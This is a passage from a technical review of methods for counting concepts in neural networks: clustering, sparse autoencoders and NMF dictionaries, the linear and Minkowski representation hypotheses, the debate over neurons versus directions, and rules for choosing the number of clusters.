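| 2 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Kowal and colleagues also analysed every layer of VGG-16 and two other networks, using ten classes. The number of clusters peaked 30 to 40 per cent of the way through the network, at around 20 per class, and fell to about two in the final layer, typically one for the object and one for the background.

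These numbers are averages per class, not counts for the whole network. At 10.4 clusters per class, ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give over 10,000 clusters in the first layer. But Kowal and colleagues point out that early layers share colours and textures across classes, so merging duplicates would presumably remove most of these clusters.

The analysts' settings probably affect the numbers per class too. The peak of 20 is close to the limit of 25, and a higher limit might well have given a higher peak. The pruning rule may also account for part of the fall towards the final layer. Its threshold follows an S-shaped curve that apparently depends on the number of segments in the layer. With the published constants, the threshold is about 9 pictures for a layer with 100 segments and about 48 for one with 2,000. If k-means divides the segments into 25 clusters, the average cluster has 4 members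 in the layer with 100 segments, which is too few to pass, and 80 in the layer with 2,000, which is enough. A layer with few, large segments would therefore lose more of its clusters, whatever it had learned.

In ResNet50, Kowal and colleagues found more clusters in early layers than in late ones, while Bäuerle and colleagues generally found the opposite. This is probably because Kowal's group clustered small segments from pictures of a single class, and Bäuerle's group clustered whole pictures. Bäuerle and colleagues suggest that whole pictures rarely form groups in early layers because they seldom share the same mix of colours and line segments. Small segments from a single class are much more likely to match. On this evidence, we cannot yet use clustering to determine even whether the number of concepts rises or falls with depth.

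### Cluster centres as directions

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used k-means to find directions. They averaged each neuron's activations over the spatial grid, then clustered the pictures by cosine similarity. Each cluster's centre is a vector, so they used it as a direction and compared these directions with single neurons.

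For this comparison they needed a score that did not require people. Their interpretability index is the average similarity between the five pictures that activate a direction most strongly. They mainly measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares two pictures using the activations the pictures produce in another trained network. The index is high if all five pictures show green stripes, and low if they show a clock, a cauliflower and three unrelated objects.

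Klindt and colleagues checked this measure of similarity against answers that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected from people. Each participant saw nine pictures that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would also activate it strongly. Klindt and colleagues had a program answer the same questions by choosing the new picture that most resembled one of the nine strong ones. In the first two blocks of layers in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the program agreed moderately with people, scoring up to 0.71 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower in later blocks. Klindt and colleagues describe the measure as a good first proxy.

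Klindt and colleagues then applied the index to the first block of another ResNet50, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. The check against people therefore doesn't directly cover the network they scored. The k-means directions scored higher than the block's 256 output neurons and than directions from three standard matrix methods and sparse autoencoders. The k-means average was −0.0159, against −0.0188 for the best autoencoder, in arbitrary units where higher is better. When they moved gradually from one k-means centre to another, the index dropped sharply in between, so the centres were not arbitrary points.

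Some of this advantage did not come from training, since clusters also scored higher than neurons in an untrained copy of the network with random weights. The pictures in a cluster were most alike in colour before training and in class label afterwards. To count the concepts a network has learned, one would need to know how many interpretable clusters the untrained copy gives.

The most important result for counting is that the index stayed about the same when Klindt and colleagues set the number of clusters, K, to 128, 256 and 512. Suppose 60 per cent of the directions score high enough to pass as recognisable at every K. The layer would then have 77, 154 or 307 recognisable directions, depending on which K the analyst chose.

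The index scores each direction on its own, so an analyst cannot use it to choose between these totals. If 512 clusters split blue skies into pale, deep, hazy and evening blue, each of the four has five very similar top pictures and can score as high as a single "blue sky" cluster would, or higher. Leaving a concept out of the list doesn't lower any direction's score either. To settle on a count, the analyst also has to find out which candidates are duplicates and which concepts are missing from the list.

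### Where clusters and concepts differ

If the analyst keeps the full grid, position can outweigh content. Suppose a neuron has a grid of two positions, and an animal produces an activation of 5 wherever it appears. A picture with the animal on the left gives (5, 0), one with it on the right gives (0, 5), and an empty picture gives (0, 0). The two animal pictures are about 7.1 apart, but each is only 5 from the empty one. Averaging over the grid solves this problem because both animal pictures then give 2.5.

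Backgrounds are harder to deal with, because the network may be using them. In the last two ResNet50 layers that Kowal and colleagues show for "tow truck", over half of the clusters are mainly about the background. A background can be a good concept, but it can also make a cluster look like something else. In a late layer of a ResNet, Bäuerle and colleagues found a cluster of people holding fish, and almost all the training pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, show someone holding one. If a participant writes "fish", it is unclear whether they have recognised what the cluster responds to.

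Another problem is that k-means has to put every vector in a cluster, so vectors that fit nowhere can end up together. *Explaining the Impact of Training on Vision Models via Activation Clustering* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) gives a possible example. It introduces NAVE, a method for dividing pictures into regions that a network processes similarly. NAVE combines the activations of several layers at each grid position and clusters the positions, usually into 5 or 10 groups. When Boubekki and colleagues used hierarchical clustering to divide the positions from all the training pictures of birds into ten groups, one group contained heads, tails, long feathers, eyes and a watermark.

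Boubekki and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has identified all of these as features of birds. They may be right, but with the number of groups fixed at ten, a group of leftovers could look much the same. Increasing the number of groups and checking whether the watermark separates from the feathers would help distinguish between these explanations.

Another of their experiments shows why it is risky to conclude that a network lacks a concept because no cluster matches it. They used a picture of a person in front of a car and a classifier whose ten classes included cars but not people. Over twenty runs, the person's outline was visible with 10 clusters, but with 5 it blended into the objects behind. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, the outline was visible with both 5 and 10 clusters.

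A density-based method can treat images that fit no cluster as noise and discard them. Some of these images may contain rare concepts, so they are worth checking before anyone reports a total number of concepts.

A concept can also be spread over several clusters. This may be why classifiers detected clusters more accurately than concepts in Bíla and Farkaš's 2025 study of handwritten digits, even though the classifiers could draw curved boundaries, so a concept did not have to lie along a single direction. Both kinds of classifier improved over the three layers towards the output, which suggests that concepts become easier to separate in later layers, at least in a pilot study with simple pictures. Bíla and Farkaš do not report the figures a count would need, which are how many clusters they found and how many each concept was spread over.

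Finally, ordinary clustering puts each vector in only one group, although most patches show several things at once. Bäuerle and colleagues found a cluster of red trucks in a small network, and this cluster combines two concepts. A person needs 18 concepts to describe ten kinds of object in eight colours, but there are 80 combinations. Clustering might return the ten objects, the eight colours, the 80 combinations or some mixture of these. It cannot return all 18 concepts, because every red truck would have to be in two clusters.

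### Letting a patch belong to several clusters

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) uses directional clustering, which lets a patch belong strongly to several clusters at once. Each cluster has a direction w and a threshold b. A patch with activation vector x has membership σ(w·x − b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The method calculates membership separately for each cluster, so a patch can score close to 1 for both "red" and "truck".

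To stop every patch from belonging to every cluster, the method divides a patch's memberships by their sum and penalises the entropy of the result, which measures how widely they are spread. Memberships of (1, 0, 0) have an entropy of 0 bits, while (1, 1, 0) becomes (½, ½, 0), which has an entropy of 1 bit. A patch can therefore belong to a second cluster, but this increases the penalty. Other penalties discourage clusters that contain almost every patch or almost none.

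The method also uses the rest of the network. It shifts the patches of a picture until every membership is exactly one half, and adjusts the clusters so that the network's prediction for the shifted picture is as uncertain as possible. The reasoning is that if the network's predictions depend on these concepts, no prediction should be clearly favoured when all of the concepts are ambiguous.

Doumanoglou and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with known concepts. They built vectors of eight numbers from three concepts and two directions of noise. Each artificial picture had two patches with one concept each, and each of the three classes had a different pair of concepts. The method found three clusters, each of which matched one concept perfectly (an IoU of 1.0).

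This is a good result for finding concepts but a weak test of counting them, because the method was given three clusters and there were three concepts. A more informative test would give it ten clusters and check whether seven stay empty. They might not, since the training penalises clusters with few members.

Doumanoglou and colleagues also argue, without running k-means, that it would fail on this data. All the activations are positive, so every cluster centre would have only positive coordinates, while the true directions have some negative ones. This argument is about recovering directions, though, and k-means might still have sorted the patches into the right three groups, which is all a count requires.

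They then applied directional clustering to the last convolutional layer of ResNet18, which has 512 neurons, in a version trained on scenes. For each setting, they used Network Dissection to match the clusters to the labels in Broden. One of the method's two variants gave these results, and the other came within five labels of it each time:

| Clusters requested | Clusters that matched a label | Different labels |
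|---|---|---|
| 384 | 307 (80%) | 194 (51%) |
| 448 | 364 (81%) | 223 (50%) |
| 512 | 407 (79%) | 269 (53%) |

The 512 neurons matched 204 different labels, so the same number of clusters covered more concepts with fewer duplicates. But the number of different labels rose almost in proportion to the number of clusters requested. All three rows are for the same layer, and they don't show where the count would stop rising.

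## Counting neurons, directions or regions

If a patch can belong to several clusters at once, each cluster works as a direction, and the total can be much smaller. Suppose a patch can be red or not, striped or not, and furry or not, and these attributes are independent. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of patch. A method that puts every patch in exactly one group needs eight groups to separate them. Three directions, one per attribute, are enough, because the three readings together identify the kind of patch. In general, m independent attributes may need up to 2^m groups but only m directions, so ten attributes may need up to 1,024 groups but only 10 directions.

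The figure of 1,024 is a maximum. If no patch shows more than two of the ten attributes, only 56 kinds are possible (1 with none, 10 with one and 45 with two). Directions also lose their advantage when attributes exclude one another, since ten breeds of dog give ten groups and ten directions. Some attributes have no natural number of values. A curve can face any way, so a network could cover all orientations with eight detectors 45 degrees apart or 36 spaced 10 degrees apart.

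### Dictionary learning

The standard way to find directions without labels is dictionary learning. The analyst stacks the activation vectors in a matrix A, with one row per patch and one column per neuron, and looks for two matrices whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ ZD

Each row of D, the dictionary, is a direction. Each row of Z is a recipe for one patch, listing how much of each direction it contains. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the dictionary has two entries:

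- wheel = (1, 0, 2)
- grass = (0, 3, 1)

A patch with the activation vector (2, 3, 5) is then 2 × wheel + 1 × grass, so its row in Z is (2, 1). A patch of plain grass might have the vector (0, 6, 2) and the row (0, 2). The algorithm starts with only the activation vectors and must work out both Z and D. The analyst fixes the number of entries in advance, as with K in k-means. K-means is the special case in which every row of Z has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

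Many pairs of matrices fit about equally well, so each method adds restrictions. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in Z or D, so entries can add to one another but never cancel. This suits layers that replace negative activations with zero. The algorithm alternates between improving Z with D fixed and improving D with Z fixed until the difference between A and ZD stops shrinking.

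A sparse autoencoder (SAE) calculates each recipe with a small network instead of searching for it. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, write it as two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first step is the encoder. It subtracts an offset from the activation vector x, forms one weighted sum per dictionary entry, adds a bias to each and replaces negative results with zero (the function ReLU). The second step is the decoder, which multiplies each direction by its activation and adds everything up to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights and biases to make a loss as small as possible. A common choice is:

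L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_c)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, which keeps most entries of c at zero, and a higher λ leaves fewer entries active. Järve and colleagues instead used BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in a batch of inputs, so the analyst sets the average number of active entries directly.

The example of three colours in two neurons shows how an SAE can find more directions than there are neurons. Here the encoder and decoder both use the three colour arrows as weights, all biases are zero, and λ = 0.1. Pure red, (1, 0), gives the activations (1, 0, 0) and is reconstructed perfectly, so the loss is only the sparsity penalty of 0.1. Red and green together give (½, √3/2). Their activations are ½ each, and the reconstruction is half the correct length, so the loss is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. If the two colours seldom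 occur together, this error rarely matters, and the dictionary has three good entries for a layer with two neurons.

The penalty on activity can also push the total back up towards 2^m. Suppose "red" and "truck" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a red truck has strength 1 in both. Separate entries for "red" and "truck" then add 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum that λ multiplies. A single "red truck" entry of length 1, pointing halfway between them, adds only √2, about 1.41. If red trucks are common and the dictionary has spare entries, training will tend to favour the combined entry. So m directions may be enough to describe the patches, but an SAE with more than m entries can use the extra ones for combinations. Järve and colleagues mention such mixtures among the known problems of SAEs, and treat the entries as candidate features, some of which may have no meaning for people.

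### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual justification for large dictionaries is the linear representation hypothesis. As Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, state it, every activation vector is a weighted sum of directions from one dictionary, under three conditions:

1. Overcompleteness: the dictionary has far more directions than the layer has neurons.
2. Quasi-orthogonality: the directions are nearly perpendicular. If all of them have length 1, the dot product of any two lies between −ε and ε for some small ε.
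3. Sparsity: each activation vector uses only a few of the directions.

The second and third conditions limit interference between features. If two directions overlap slightly, each adds a little noise to the reading of the other, and the total noise stays small as long as few features are active at once.

A layer with 768 neurons can have at most 768 exactly perpendicular directions. If the analyst accepts small overlaps, the maximum grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Under the hypothesis, the number of neurons therefore no longer limits the count, and the new maximum is too large to be useful. The hypothesis also doesn't predict how many of the possible directions a trained network uses.

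### Dictionaries of 10,000 and 32,000 features

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 features from the penultimate layer of a ResNet50 that sorts pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The layer has 2,048 neurons at each position of a 7 by 7 grid, so the 1.2 million training pictures gave about 58 million activation vectors, to which they applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). For a new picture, they kept the features fixed and solved for the non-negative weights that best reconstructed its activations. Replacing the original activations with these reconstructions left the classifier's predictions unchanged in over 99 per cent of cases.

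The total of 10,000 comes from the researchers' decision to allow ten concepts per class, and the 99 per cent result does not confirm it. No activation in this layer is negative, so a dictionary with one entry for each of the 2,048 neurons would satisfy the same rules and reconstruct every activation perfectly. The result shows that 10,000 directions are enough to preserve the predictions, but not that the network has 10,000 features, or even more than 2,048.

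The 10,000 are also candidates. Inspecting them all by hand was impractical, so the team sorted them into 150 groups and closely examined 30 of the groups.

In the ResNet50 study, Fel and colleagues measured how well a linear readout could recover each feature from earlier layers. Simple colour features, such as the green of grass or the blue of sky, were readable through most of the network, while object parts such as ears tended to become readable only near the end. ResNet50 has shortcuts that carry information past its intermediate steps, and the simple features seem to travel along these. A count for the whole network that adds up the counts from each layer will therefore include "green" many times.

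The larger dictionary comes from DINOv2, a vision transformer. This kind of network cuts a picture into patches, turns each patch into a vector and repeatedly mixes information between the vectors. DINOv2 was trained on unlabelled pictures and is not itself a classifier, but other programs use its vectors for tasks such as classification or estimating depth. The version that Fel, Wang and colleagues studied produces 261 vectors of 768 numbers for each picture: 256 for the patches, one that summarises the picture, and four extra vectors, called "registers", that have no position.

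One study trained an SAE with 32,000 entries, 8 of them active per vector, on 1.4 million ImageNet pictures. Ordinary SAEs learn different dictionaries on different runs, so the study used a more stable kind in which every direction must be a mixture of real activation vectors.

| | ResNet50 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each vector | 2,048 | 768 |
| Directions | 10,000 | 32,000 |
| Directions per number | about 5 | about 42 |
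| Method | NMF | SAE |
| Quality of reconstruction | same prediction in over 99% of cases | over 88% of variance |

Here too the analysts chose the number of directions before training. The two rows of directions therefore do not show that DINOv2 has three times as many concepts as ResNet50. Fel and colleagues could have chosen 10,000 for DINOv2 and 32,000 for ResNet50 instead.

DINOv2's dictionary illustrates how relatively few directions can form a very large number of combinations. There are about 3 × 10³¹ ways to choose 8 of its 32,000 entries, and no clustering could give each combination its own group.

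Some entries would be awkward to count. Fel and colleagues found a family they call "Elsewhere" concepts, which are active all over a picture except on the object. One is active around a rabbit but not on it, and stops being active if the rabbit is removed. A person who looked only at the highlighted patches would probably call it "background". Hundreds of entries are active only on the registers, and seem to respond to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur or lighting. Three others are active across the entire collection and indicate a patch's position, such as left or bottom. Network Dissection's list left out positions, and someone counting visual patterns would have to decide whether to do the same.

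### Testing the hypothesis on DINOv2

Fel and colleagues also used the DINOv2 dictionary to examine the linear representation hypothesis. They had largely built in two of its conditions, having more directions than dimensions and sparsity, by choosing 32,000 directions for 768 dimensions and 8 active entries per vector. The three position entries are an exception to sparsity. The main condition left open was whether the directions would be nearly perpendicular.

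Most pairs of directions in the dictionary overlapped little, but more of them overlapped strongly than in a set of random directions. Training had moved the dictionary away from evenly spread directions, and many directions crowded into a small part of the space. This is evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis, though the method may be partly responsible. The activation vectors are themselves unevenly spread, and every dictionary entry had to be a mixture of them. Fel and colleagues also point out that a method trained to reconstruct activations well will put more entries where the activations vary most.

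A few pairs of directions were almost exactly opposite, such as those for white shirts and black shirts. An SAE's activations cannot be negative, so it needs two dictionary entries for an axis that runs from white to black. If the network represents shirt colour as a single axis, counting entries counts that axis twice. Merging opposites would lower the total, but people would recognise "white shirt" and "black shirt" as two concepts.

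### Concepts as regions

Fel and colleagues propose an alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, in which concepts are points or bounded regions. Its basic element is the archetype, an extreme example such as the most rabbit-like rabbit. Archetypes come in groups, and the network combines those within a group in a convex mixture, with weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. The activation vector is the sum of the mixtures from a few groups. For an image patch showing part of a rabbit, one group might contribute "mostly rabbit, a little hare", another "left of centre" and a third "foreground".

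Under the linear hypothesis, an activation can move along the "rabbit" direction indefinitely, becoming more rabbit-like, whereas under this one it can go no further than the archetype. The possible mixtures of one group's archetypes fill a region with those archetypes at its corners. The set of all points made by adding one point from each of several such regions is called a Minkowski sum.

Part of the argument comes from how transformers work. An attention head, the component that moves information between patches, outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that add up to 1. The layer adds the outputs of its heads, and Fel and colleagues prove that this produces sums of convex mixtures. They also mention that DINOv2's training compared its outputs with two sets of 128,000 learned prototypes, which may encourage the network to place its vectors between landmarks.

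Their experiments are less conclusive. A straight line between two activation vectors soon leaves the area where real vectors lie, whereas a path through neighbouring vectors stays close to them. In another test, mixtures of ten archetypes reconstructed the vectors of a picture with less error than the SAE. The ten archetypes were specific to each picture, while the SAE had to use one dictionary of 32,000 directions for all of them, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Fel and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say that other geometries could produce the same patterns.

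If that account is right, an analyst again has to choose what to count. Suppose a layer has one group of ten animals, one of three positions and one of two depths. The analyst could count 3 groups, 15 archetypes or 60 combinations of one archetype from each group. Patches between two archetypes belong partly to both, so counting regions also requires a rule for where one region ends and the next begins.

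The activations may not even determine what the groups are. For example, the possible activation vectors of a layer with two neurons might fill a regular hexagon. A regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles, one of them upside down, which would mean two attributes with three archetypes each. It is also the sum of three line segments, which would mean three attributes with two archetypes each. The shape alone therefore doesn't determine whether the layer has two attributes or three.

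Fel and colleagues state that the sum usually has no unique decomposition. Better clustering or a larger dictionary would not help, because the set of vectors lacks the information needed to identify the parts. They suggest looking for it in the attention weights and the earlier layers, where the network has not yet added the parts together.

### The case for neurons

Researchers adopted dictionaries largely because neurons seemed too polysemantic to study. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, the essay on InceptionV1, and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire.

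When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. For the new essay, he trained an improved version of the same size on the same data, using newer architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in this version's last layer are easily interpretable.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the small ones stood for coarser concepts, rather than the mixtures of unrelated concepts that superposition would predict. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one might have separate neurons for specific cars.

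*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press report on the essay, describes a more extreme test. Cammarata cut InceptionV1's layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were still interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general and replaced ten earlier neurons that had each detected curves at a different angle.

If this holds widely, the designers of a network strongly influence how many concepts each layer has, because they choose the number of neurons and training then makes the concepts coarse or fine enough to fit. The ten curve detectors would count as ten concepts in the wide layer and as part of one concept in the narrow layer, although both networks respond to curves. This would also fit the rise in unique detectors when Bau and colleagues first widened AlexNet's conv5.

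Cammarata also reinterprets the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. 高 explains that earlier synthetic pictures of what activates the neuron may have included whiskers and fur only because ImageNet has so many animals. Cammarata's team kept the activations of the synthetic pictures closer to those of real ones and looked at what suppressed the neuron most. They concluded that it detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and the spray of a fireboat activated it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it.

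Under the old interpretation, this neuron was a failure or a mixture of at least two concepts, but under the new one it is a single recognised concept. It could also count as two, V shapes and round shapes, if each end of the scale gets its own entry, as with the white and black shirts. A sufficiently abstract description can cover almost any two things, so the V-shape account needs to predict the neuron's response to pictures that nobody used to develop it. The foxes and flames are encouraging because they are neither cats nor cars.

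Some neurons remain harder to describe in one phrase. Cammarata attributes most of them to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect related features during training. In a language model, one neuron first detected the sound "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but the original sound and the final phrase have nothing obvious in common. 高 gives a visual example that runs from yellow rapeseed flowers to green broccoli. Someone who traced the whole path might count one concept, while a participant who saw only the flowers and broccoli would probably report two, or none.

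A count of recognised concepts also needs a stricter standard than "easily interpretable". Cammarata himself warns that such percentages depend on what one accepts as "one thing" and on how far one looks into weak activations.

### Evidence for directions in the same network

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the original network. Gorton trained SAEs on its five earliest stages, with dictionaries two to eight times the number of neurons, and looked most closely at curve detectors in layer 3b. The neurons there cover only some orientations. Some of the SAE's directions matched the known curve neurons, and others covered several of the missing orientations.

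Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three entries, one for each orientation and one that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on activity. In these, the double-curve entry became weaker and the two single-curve entries became stronger. The neuron could therefore count as one candidate, three, or, if this trend continued, two.

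These results are good evidence that the neurons of layer 3b miss some patterns a person would recognise. They are chosen examples, though, and Gorton doesn't claim to have shown how common such patterns are. Filling a gap between two curve detectors is also a weaker result than finding a new kind of pattern. A layer with detectors for two neighbouring orientations can represent the orientation between them by activating both, and whether to count that orientation separately depends on how finely one divides the range of orientations.

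According to 高, Cammarata found that SAE features respond to a range of inputs several times broader than the neurons do, and 高 suggests that many supposedly disentangled features could be artefacts of the SAE. In most of Gorton's examples, the features are narrower than the neurons. One neuron in 3b responds to boundaries, preferably with fur on one side, and the SAE split it into a general boundary detector and a detector for boundaries with fur. Both findings could be true of different SAEs, since the dictionary size and the penalty on activity affect how broad the features are.

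Neither Gorton's study nor the earlier pilot that favoured SAE features over neurons used Cammarata's improved architecture.

### The debate about language models

Evidence from language models also supports counting neurons. Each neuron has a positive and a negative pole, and Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of these "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In November 2026 he and others at Goodfire published more detailed measurements in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts", which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many blocks of neurons.

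Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in these blocks, and the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then sorted each neuron's activations into modes, meaning groups of contexts in which the neuron does the same job. Most neurons had a single mode or one that clearly dominated. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since even a vague description such as "sports" would rule out most of it. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

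Modes can also be counted. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a similar way to split polysemantic neurons in *PURE*, by finding the separate circuits involved and treating each as a purer feature. Doing this for every neuron would give a total somewhat above the number of neurons, without requiring a learned dictionary.

Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) responded with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number per piece of text rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if every neuron has a clear meaning, a complete account of one prediction could be very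 long. This result doesn't contradict the claim that the neurons are interpretable, and inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the figure of 90 per cent.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire's results depend on, and suggests trying gibberish, newly invented patterns and malicious prompts. The same worry applies to pictures, as with the neuron for clocks and cauliflowers.

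Shone and Dunlap (2026) support the case for neurons with a different kind of evidence. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds the word "John" in both cases. Someone might count two concepts from the neuron's inputs but would count only one from its output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

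Both sides may be right about different parts of a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, distinguishes the residual stream, the vector that each block reads and adds to, from the neurons inside the blocks. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not in the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. The 32,000 directions of DINOv2 describe its last layer's output vectors, which belong to the residual stream. A large dictionary could therefore be appropriate there even if each neuron inside DINOv2's blocks is fully readable on its own.

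### What would decide between the views

Polysemantic neurons alone don't establish superposition, as the example of two features rotated by 45 degrees showed. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three possible causes of polysemantic neurons other than superposition, including such rotated features. If rotation is the cause, there are at most as many features as neurons, and the analyst needs to rotate the axes but doesn't need a larger dictionary. A clear neuron doesn't rule out superposition either, since some features may have their own neuron while others share neurons.

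A more direct test would use a deliberately undersized layer, such as Cammarata's version of 3b with ten neurons. Researchers could make pictures in which, say, 40 visual patterns occur independently and rarely, and train a linear readout for each pattern on the layer's activations. If the layer has only ten coarse concepts, the readouts should confuse patterns that share a neuron, such as curves at different angles. If it uses superposition, the readouts should detect many more than ten patterns with little interference.

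Curves and edges appear together in almost every photograph, so a late layer that represents many rare objects would be a better place to look for superposition than layer 3b.

It also matters whether the network uses such a direction. *Zoom In* showed a car feature apparently spreading into a set of dog neurons, as if stored there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination. 高 adds that the supposed dog neurons turned out to detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. Defenders of superposition could answer with a circuit in which later neurons recover a feature from unrelated neurons and lose it when researchers remove that one direction. Cammarata knows of no second published example with the right structure.

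A simpler experiment would be the most useful for counting recognisable concepts. Researchers could take neurons, SAE directions and random directions from the same layer of both the original and the improved InceptionV1, and show people images that activate each one without revealing its type. The images should cover the whole range of activations, because a neuron whose top nine images all show one concept may respond to something else at half strength. If people recognise concepts in neurons as often as in SAE directions in the improved network but not in the original, the need for an SAE would depend on the architecture.

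## Deciding how finely to divide

Analysts counting clusters, neurons or directions must decide how many candidates to ask for and which to merge afterwards. These two decisions can change the total more than anything else in the procedure. Fel and colleagues ran k-means on their 10,000 ResNet50 directions to sort them into 150 groups, with an average of about 67 in each. They examined 30 groups, deliberately choosing a mix of simple and complex ones that included sky, watermarks, ears, whiskers and insect legs.

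The same dictionary for the same layer therefore gives a total of 10,000 directions or 150 groups. The researchers chose both numbers, so neither is a measurement of the network. The figure of 150 is also not a count of recognised concepts, because k-means groups directions that lie close together, and nobody tested whether people see a single concept in each group.

### Rules for choosing the number

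The silhouette score compares how well an item fits its own cluster with how well it would fit the next one. Let a be the item's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is:

s = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

An image patch whose average distance is 0.4 to the other patches in its cluster and 0.7 to those in the nearest other cluster scores (0.7 − 0.4)/0.7 = 0.43. Scores run from −1 to 1. The analyst averages them over all the items, repeats this for different values of K (the number of clusters), and keeps the K with the highest average.

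The second rule is to pick the K where the reconstruction curve bends. As K grows, the error may fall steeply at first and then level off. An analyst who uses this rule assumes that each real concept reduces the error a lot and that further divisions reduce it little.

An invented example with eight pictures and one neuron illustrates both rules. The neuron's activations are 0 and 1 for two terriers, 4 and 5 for two hounds, 20 and 21 for two vans, and 24 and 25 for two buses.

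| K | Clusters | Average silhouette | Squared error J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | everything together | undefined | 834 |
| 2 | dogs, vehicles | 0.85 | 34 |
| 3 | one of these two divided | 0.79 | 18 |
| 4 | terriers, hounds, vans, buses | 0.75 | 2 |
| 5 | one pair divided into single pictures | 0.55 | 1.5 |

The silhouette score is highest at two clusters, although the four smaller groups are just as real. The error curve also bends at two on a linear scale, but on a logarithmic scale it bends again at four.

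The silhouette also assumes that every item belongs to one compact cluster with space around it. A red truck that is close to other red things and to other trucks scores badly in either cluster. A cluster with a single member scores zero by convention, which counts against rare concepts.

With real dictionaries, how reconstruction error changes with dictionary size depends on the pictures. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, measured reconstruction error on test pictures for dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the error fell over the whole range. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, it rose with dictionary size for two types of SAE. They suspect overfitting, since the bird pictures are less varied.

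Description length is a third rule, which replaces the search for a bend with a minimum. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activation vectors to someone else. Among the SAEs that reconstruct the vectors equally well, the best is the one whose code needs the fewest bits. If n entries are active, each activation takes B bits, and the dictionary has D entries, one vector costs at most about:

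n × (B + log₂ D)

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify an active entry. A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active entries, but each takes more bits to identify. A published SAE on the language model GPT-2 has 25,000 entries, with 65 of them active and 7 bits per activation, so the total is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 neurons directly would take 5,376 bits.

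At the other extreme is a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied B by log₂ D. Adding the two terms, as the formula does, gives about 2,006. The SAE's description is still the shortest, though by a smaller margin, and its reconstruction is imperfect while the other two are exact. The formula also leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself, an impossibly large number in the extreme case.

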